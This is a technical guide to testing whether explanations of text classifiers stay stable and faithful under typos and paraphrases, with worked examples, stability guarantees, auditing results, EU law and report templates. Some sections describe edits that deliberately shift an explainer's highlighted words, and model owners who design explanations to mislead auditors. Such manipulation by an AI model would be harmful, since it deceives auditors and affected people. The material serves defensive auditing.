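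On Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions, this training raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 93.5%. On texts in which GPT-4o had added misleading keywords or replaced the original ones, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 85.0%. This test favored the trained model because the keywords came from the same scoring method that had supplied part of the prior. The explanations also became more faithful by the usual measures. Deleting the highlighted words lowered the model's confidence by 68% instead of 57%, and keeping only those words lowered it by 24% instead of 36%. The study did not measure whether explanations stayed the same after an edit, so attribution priors are still unproven as a way to make explanations more stable.

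Switching to a larger LLM may also reduce flips, though Zhang and colleagues weigh that gain against the higher cost of running the model.

### Reporting ties, groups and recurring rules

An interface that must highlight one word makes that word look clearly more important than the next, even if its score is only 0.01 higher. Highlighting both "refund" and "rude" would be more accurate whenever the interval for the difference between their scores includes zero.

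A developer can also cut off the list of words at the largest drop in score. For the shop message, the largest drop in leave-one-out scores comes after "late", from 0.15 to 0.03. If LIME had the same average scores and the same noise as in the averaging example, averaging 16 runs would almost always put "refund", "rude" and "late" above the other two words, though the order of the three could still vary. The reader learns less about which word mattered most, but she can rely on what the list does show.

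Another option is to score units larger than single words. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) adapt LIME and SHAP to score parts of a long text that an LLM uses to write an answer. After an edit, a phrase such as "your support was rude" should be easier to match than its four words separately.

But larger units are not always more stable. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tests a method for finding which turns of a conversation, and which passages within them, are evidence of an LLM's safety failure. Paraphrasing the user's turns lowered the F1 score for finding the right turns from 61.9 to 46.9, but lowered the score for the smaller passages only from 91.4 to 88.0. A developer should test the chosen unit on real paraphrases before relying on it.

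Similar changes can help with rules. A program can list every equally short anchor that passes the precision threshold, such as "refund and rude" and "refund and late", instead of returning just one, so that readers don't assume it is the only valid rule. For a global rule set, a developer can extract the rules five times and keep those that appear in at least four of the runs. She then has to measure fidelity again, because the discarded rules may have covered texts that the remaining ones get wrong.

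### What a stability guarantee covers

Some methods mathematically guarantee stability, but in a different sense from the one used so far. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, call an explanation stable if showing the classifier more of the original text, beyond the explanation's words, doesn't change the label.

They first replace the classifier h with a smoothed version f that averages its output over many randomly masked copies of the text:

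f(x) = average of h(x with each word kept with probability λ).

A word can affect only the copies that keep it, which are a share λ of the total. Revealing one more word therefore changes any label's probability by at most λ. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two highest probabilities that f gives when only the explanation's words are visible. The label then stays the same when up to

r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

further words become visible, rounded down to a whole number.

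Suppose the explanation of the shop message is "refund, late, rude" and λ is 1/4. If f gives "complaint" 0.70 and "question" 0.18, r is 1.04, so the guarantee covers one more word. Since p₁ − p₂ can't exceed 1, r can't exceed 2 at this setting. With λ = 1/8 the limit is four words, but each copy then hides seven eighths of the text on average, which tends to make the classifier less accurate. Above λ = 1/2 there is no guarantee. The smoothed classifier also needs many queries per text, although Xue and colleagues reduced the number to 64 by choosing the masks systematically.

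| Change | Covered by the guarantee? |
|---|---|
| "Support" becomes visible next to "refund, late, rude" | Yes, if r is at least 1 |
| "Late" becomes "delayed" | No, because "delayed" is not in the original message |
| The customer misspells "refund" | No, for the same reason |
| The explainer highlights different words after an edit | No, because the guarantee concerns the label |

This guarantee covers only words already in the text, whereas optimal robust explanations allow replacement words within set bounds. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one. It also doesn't show that the visible words give the same label as the full message. A tester has to check that separately, or she may certify an explanation that reliably leads to the wrong label.

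Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, remove the need for smoothing by asking how often the label holds instead of whether it always does. Their stability rate is

τᵣ = P(the label stays the same when up to r more words become visible),

where every permitted set of extra words is equally likely. The tester draws N sets at random, runs the classifier on each and counts how often the label stays the same. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within ε of the true rate if

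N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, 738 samples are enough, however long the text is. If the label stays the same in every sample, 59 are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it changes for at most 5% of the sets, though an attacker could still choose one of those sets.

Short texts don't need sampling. With three of the shop message's 11 words in the explanation, there are 37 ways to reveal up to two of the other eight, so 37 queries give the exact rate. Querying all 256 combinations of those eight words would show whether any set of extra words changes the label.

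The stability rates of LIME, SHAP, two gradient-based methods and a random choice of words were harder to tell apart on tweets classified by RoBERTa than on images. A high rate for a text is therefore weak evidence that the explainer chose the right words. Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally raised the rate with little loss of accuracy. In theory, λ = 0.5 halves the gap between 1 and their lower bound on the rate, so a bound of 0.80 would become 0.90. Smoothing required 32 times as many queries in their stability experiments.

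### Checking that a stable explanation is still faithful

A remedy can also make explanations more stable by making them depend less on the classifier. The longest-word explainer is the extreme case, but a developer can do this by accident. Suppose she tries to steady the leave-one-out scores by averaging them with fixed scores from a dictionary of service terms, which gives "support" 0.30 and every other word zero. In the original message, "support" now scores 0.165 and "refund" 0.12. If a typo moves the measured score of "refund" from 0.24 to 0.20 and that of "rude" from 0.21 to 0.25, the top word in the old explanation changes from "refund" to "rude". The top word in the new explanation is still "support", even though that word hardly affects the classifier's decision.

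Xue and colleagues note that their own definition has a similar loophole, because an explanation that selects every word is always stable. FAR training carries a less obvious risk, because it rewards a classifier for keeping its integrated-gradients scores unchanged even when an edit has changed the evidence the classifier uses. Ivankay and colleagues did not test whether the more stable explanations were also faithful.

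Anyone who makes explanations more stable should therefore test their faithfulness before and after the remedy. Cai and colleagues edited only words with scores above 0.1 in absolute value, so an explainer that gives small scores would have fewer words to edit and would look less faithful for that reason alone. Deleting the same number of words for every explainer avoids this. If the remedy changes the classifier, the tester should also measure how the original and changed versions react when random words are deleted, because a smoothed classifier barely reacts to any single deletion, and even a correct explanation of it would show only a small effect.

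Planting a cue in a text makes it possible to test an explainer's stability and faithfulness together. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven explainers for LLMs with a version of the needle-in-a-haystack task, which hides relevant information in a long, irrelevant text. The explainers often marked irrelevant text as important, and the error grew with the length of the input. Their own method was 10 to 30% more accurate and worked on prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, but this result doesn't measure stability under edits.

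A tester could extend the task to edits by paraphrasing only the irrelevant text. She could then delete the planted cue to check whether the classifier still relies on it. If it does, a good explainer should highlight the cue both before and after the paraphrase. Using a different cue in each text would expose an explainer that always returns the same words.

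## Using explanations and rules as audit evidence

An auditor usually wants explanations to support a particular claim, and different claims need different tests. The table gives three examples for the shop's classifier.

| Claim | Stability result it needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier labelled this message a complaint because of "refund" | "Refund" stays on top in repeated runs and after small edits to this message | A typo elsewhere in the message puts "rude" on top |
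| The classifier ignores customers' names | The label stays the same when only the name changes | Two messages that differ only in the name get different labels |
| The classifier treats requests for refunds as complaints | The rules still match the classifier's labels when customers misspell or reword their requests | The classifier labels reworded requests as questions, but the rules call them complaints |

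### Justifying one decision

A flip rate averaged over thousands of texts is little help in judging one disputed message, but a short message is easy to test thoroughly. The shop message has only 31 different swaps of neighbouring letters. Leave-one-out explanations of the original and all 31 misspelt versions take 384 queries. If "refund" keeps the highest score in all 32, no single swap can change the stated reason. The auditor still has to check that the reason is true, for example by deleting "refund" together with the other high-scoring words.

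Zhang and colleagues report that when they used encoders without such a test to sort personnel cases and screen for financial compliance, auditors objected because correcting a typo changed the reason given for a risk flag. They don't report how many cases were affected. For audit and compliance work, they recommend a decoder with 70 billion parameters, at 636 times the cost of BERT. That figure is 70 billion divided by BERT's 110 million parameters, so it is probably not a measured cost. Even with the larger model, the top word changed in about one in twelve cases.

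Burger and colleagues attacked LIME's explanations of 300 tweets containing hate speech. The classifier still flagged the edited tweets correctly, and their similarity to the originals, measured with a sentence encoder, was above 0.9. But the word LIME had ranked first often fell out of the top two, which could lead a content moderator to dismiss a correct flag.

The average effect was moderate. About 78% of the top two words stayed in the top two. This is an average loss of 0.44 words per tweet, so at least 56% of the tweets kept both words. Some of the loss probably came from LIME's variation between runs. On another dataset of short texts in the same study, running LIME again replaced 7 to 13% of the top two words. If the hate-speech tweets behaved similarly, this variation would account for between a third and three fifths of the 22% loss.

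Burger and colleagues conclude that an attacker can make a system give correct predictions for the wrong reasons. Their experiment shows only that the displayed reasons changed, because they did not test whether the classifier relied on different words after the edits. It also involved no moderators. An auditor could measure how much the highlights affect moderators' decisions by showing some moderators the original explanations and others the explanations of the edited posts, then comparing how often each group overturns a correct flag.

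Such an edit can also hide a problem with the classifier. In the tweet where "thinking" rose to first place, "liberals" had ranked first and "israeli" third before the edit. An auditor who suspects that the filter reacts to any mention of a political or national group would want to see those words. After the edit, an interface that highlights only the top-ranked word would show her "thinking" instead.

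### Showing that a feature is unused

A low score for a customer's name is weak evidence that the classifier ignores names. A name can score zero in a message with many other cues and still determine the label of a vaguer message, as "refund" and "late" can in the simple classifier that looks for either word.

A more direct test is to change only the name and see whether the label changes. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, call two inputs that differ only in the suspect feature a responsive pair if they get different labels. Suppose that a share ε of all possible pairs is responsive. To find at least one with probability 1 − δ, an auditor who picks pairs at random needs about

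(1/ε) × ln(1/δ)

pairs. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 300 pairs, or 600 queries. The test works for any classifier and needs no explanations.

Yadav and colleagues then asked whether explanations could reduce the number of queries. In their setting, the owner keeps the model secret but answers each query with a label and an explanation. The table shows how many queries an auditor needs in the worst case.

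| Model | Explanation | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Counterfactual | 1 |
| Linear | Anchor | Grows with the number of features, as it does without explanations |
| Decision tree | Path through the tree | Grows with the size of the tree |

A counterfactual explanation is the closest input that gets a different label. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the shortest way to change its label is to change every feature in proportion to its weight. If the counterfactual does not change a feature such as a person's name, that feature's weight is zero and the model does not use it.

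A true anchor can give an auditor no new information. Suppose a model labels every number above some unknown threshold "positive", and the auditor learns that 12 is positive. She learns nothing more from the anchor "12 to 20 is positive", because she can already infer that every number above 12 is positive. She would have learned from the anchor "9 to 12 is positive" that the threshold is below 9. In experiments on standard datasets, typical anchors considerably reduced the number of queries, so the worst case is a pessimistic guide to how useful anchors are.

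The one-query result doesn't carry over to text, even for a linear model. Suppose a classifier computes

2 × refund + 1 × rude + 0.1 × name − 1.05,

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and a total above zero means "complaint". "Name" stands for one particular customer's name. A message that contains "refund" and the name scores 1.05. If the features could take any value, the counterfactual would lower "refund" by 0.42, "rude" by 0.21 and the name by 0.02. The last change would reveal that the model uses the name.

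But a message can't contain "rude" −0.21 times. The closest real message with a different label is the original without "refund". The name decides the label in a message with "rude" but not "refund", since the score is 0.05 with the name and −0.05 without it, but an auditor who saw that closest message might conclude that the name doesn't matter.

The one-query method also requires the auditor to know that the model is linear and the owner to answer truthfully. BERT and LLMs are not linear, and an owner who controls both the model and its explanations can design them to mislead. An auditor of a text classifier is therefore safer writing her own pairs and comparing the labels.

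If no label changes in 300 random pairs, the name could still matter in up to 1% of pairs, or up to 1,000 messages a year for a company that receives 100,000. A single pair whose labels differ would disprove the claim that names don't affect the classifier, so it is also worth searching for one, starting with messages that the classifier labels with low confidence. Swapping names will not reveal whether the classifier responds to a proxy, such as a dialect, so the auditor has to test each suspected proxy separately. Yadav and colleagues give the example of a home postcode that stands in for race in a loan decision.

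### Describing the classifier's policy

An auditor who wants to describe a classifier's policy needs rules that match the classifier's labels on the texts people send, including misspelt and reworded ones. Fidelity on clean text is not enough, because it can fall when the text is edited. For example, the fidelity of GloVE's rules for one guardrail fell from 0.83 to at most about 0.68 when an LLM added unrelated text to moderation examples.

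If two extractions give different rules that assign nearly the same labels, an auditor can still use either set to predict what the classifier will do, but she should not present either as the classifier's actual policy. For example, "the filter blocks violence" and "the filter blocks mentions of weapons" might give the same label to 95% of the texts in an archive. A company that has promised not to block news about the arms trade still needs to know which rule is right. The auditor can find out by testing the classifier on texts where the two rules disagree, such as a report on arms exports that describes no violence.

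### Checking explanations from the outside

Customers, journalists and campaign groups often cannot query a classifier and see only the decisions and explanations that people have received. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied whether such people could check the explanations by pooling them.

They treat each explanation as a simple rule that should match the classifier within a region around one input. For an anchor, the region is every input that satisfies the rule, and the prediction is the same throughout. For an input x with region Rₓ and rule gₓ, the error of the explanation is

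P( gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) ), for inputs x′ that fall in Rₓ,

where f is the classifier. The auditor chooses an acceptable error, such as 10%, and tries to estimate what share of the explanations exceed it. She receives a random sample of inputs with their labels and explanations, but cannot submit inputs of her own.

The amount of data the auditor needs depends mainly on the size of the regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the required sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of all inputs that fall in the smallest region, so halving that share about doubles the data needed. For any auditing method, there is a classifier and an explainer for which a smaller sample gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time. They also describe a method for which a sample of roughly this order is enough, although the number rises steeply if the auditor wants a precise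 estimate.

An auditor can check a rule only on inputs to which it applies, and she will rarely see one if the rule covers a small region. With 100 such inputs, she could estimate an error rate of 10% to within about 6 percentage points.

| Share of inputs in the region | Sample needed to find about 100 of them |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1.2 billion | about 116 billion |

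The last row comes from an example with inputs on three closely nested spheres, where the middle sphere has a different label from the other two. An explanation that uses a straight boundary around a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the inputs, where d is the number of dimensions. With d = 20, that limit is about one input in 1.2 billion.

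The proof assumes that at least one feature varies continuously, like a person's weight, so it does not apply directly to text. But an audit of a text classifier still needs enough inputs in each region. LIME's explanation of a 230-word film review describes copies of that review with words removed. No other reviewer will write one of those copies, so even an archive of a million reviews would not help. An anchor such as "refund and late" is easier to check because other customers' messages may contain both words. Explanations based on Shapley values don't fit the framework because it is unclear what region they describe.

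Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users alone can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that an outside auditor needs more access to the model. For text, being able to submit new messages would already help a great deal. An auditor could write or generate 100 variations of a disputed message in minutes, instead of waiting for customers to send similar ones. But her result would describe the variations she chose, so she should also use real messages wherever the archive has enough of them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also point out that an explanation can mislead in other ways even when it matches the classifier throughout its region.

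### What European law requires

Zhang and colleagues write that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to provide explanations that are "consistent and auditable". This requirement does not appear in the three most relevant articles, *Article 13*, *Article 15* and *Article 86*, whose current wording is on the European Commission's website. In the Act, a provider is the company that develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one.

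| Article | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, with instructions that cover, "where applicable", the system's ability to help explain that output | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
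| 86 | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which an affected person can request from the deployer | 2 August 2026 |

Only Article 15 mentions consistency, and it applies the word to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires protection against adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs designed to cause a model to "make a mistake". An edit that changes the highlighted words but leaves the label correct does not clearly fit that description. But a lawyer could argue that the highlights are part of the system's output, which Article 15 separately protects against manipulation by outsiders. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness, so a company should not rely on a single interpretation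 of it.

One could also reasonably argue that a reason is not "meaningful" under Article 86 if a typo changes it. But the article sets no limit on how often explanations may change, so a company that cites the Act to justify a maximum flip rate has chosen that number itself.

In July 2026, the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Articles 13 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The postponement does not mention the chapter containing Article 86, so that article keeps the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment left the general date unchanged.

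Article 86 may have little practical effect before December 2027. If a high-risk system was already in use before the high-risk rules start, the amended Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts an employer that put a recruitment classifier into service in 2025 and never significantly changes its design, and the exemption seems to cover Article 86 too. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. The shop's complaint classifier would not normally count as high-risk, so none of the three articles would apply to it.

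Data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that people are entitled to under the General Data Protection Regulation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, according to CDBF's summary of the judgment, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. If it claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it may have to give that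 information to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

The ruling gives more direct support for testing whether an explanation is faithful than for testing whether it is stable. Suppose a lender's classifier rejects a written loan application and the explanation highlights "gambling". The applicant replies that she works as an accountant for a gambling company. If the classifier would have rejected the application even without that word, she has wasted her chance to challenge the decision. The lender should therefore check whether deleting the highlighted word changes the decision. Stability also matters, because otherwise a typo could determine which reason she gets to challenge. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, applies the same standard to Article 86 in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), asking for explanations that allow consumers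 to challenge decisions effectively.

### What to put in the report

An audit report needs enough detail for readers to see which claims the tests support. The table shows what a short report on the shop's classifier might contain, using invented results for leave-one-out explanations.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Classifier version, explainer, settings and test dates |
| Texts | 300 messages drawn at random from those received in May |
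| Edits | One swap of neighbouring letters per message and, separately, one LLM paraphrase per message; two people checked that the meaning survived |
| Labels | All stayed the same |
| Re-run variation | No top word changed when the tester explained the unedited messages again; no message had tied top scores |
| Average case | The top word changed in none of the 300 messages with a letter swap and in 27 of the 300 paraphrases (9%, with a 95% interval of 6 to 12%) |
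| Worst case | A search that replaced up to two words with synonyms changed the top word in 41 of 100 messages; a person approved all 41 edits |
| Rule set | Fidelity of 91% on the original messages and 84% on the paraphrases |
| Causes | Of the 27 changes after paraphrasing, 15 reflected a real change in the classifier and eight a weakness of the explainer; four remained unclear |

The report should give the average and worst cases separately. The average, 9%, estimates how often customers' own rewording would change which word is highlighted, provided that the LLM's paraphrases resemble what customers write. In the worst case, someone could deliberately change the highlight in at least 41 messages. A better explainer might prevent the eight changes that the explainer caused, but it should not remove the 15 that correctly describe the classifier.

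The result for letter swaps looks perfect, but it has a limit. If swaps change the top word in a share p of messages, the probability of seeing no changes in 300 independent tests is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

For p = 0.01, this probability is 0.049. If the true rate were 1% or more, the test would find no changes less than 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A single change among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

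This limit covers only the kind of edit she tested. In the example, paraphrases changed the top word in 9% of the same messages. To set a 1% limit for each of six kinds of edit, she would need 300 tests per kind, with the top word unchanged in every test.

The 300 tests must also come from different messages, because swaps in the same message may all have the same result. If 20 swaps in each of 15 messages produce no changes, the upper limit could be as high as 18%.

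Even a rate well below 1% offers little protection against an attacker, who needs only one edit that works. If one typo in 200 changes the explanation's top word, an attacker who can try 1,000 independent typos has a more than 99% chance of finding one that does.

The invented results would justify this statement:

> "We swapped two neighbouring letters in each of 300 randomly chosen messages. The label and the highlighted word never changed. We are 95% confident that a random swap changes the highlighted word in less than about 1% of such messages. Paraphrases changed the highlighted word in 9% of messages, and a deliberate search for synonyms changed it in 41 of 100."

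They would not justify this one:

> "Our explanations are 99% robust, which confirms that the classifier judges complaints by their content and not by who wrote them."

The claim "99% robust" doesn't specify the kind of edit and leaves out the paraphrases and the search. The rest of the sentence is unsupported, because the tester never changed a customer's name and a stable explanation can be wrong. If she replaced the name in 300 random messages and no label changed, she could write, "We are 95% confident that changing the customer's name in this way changes the label of less than about 1% of such messages."
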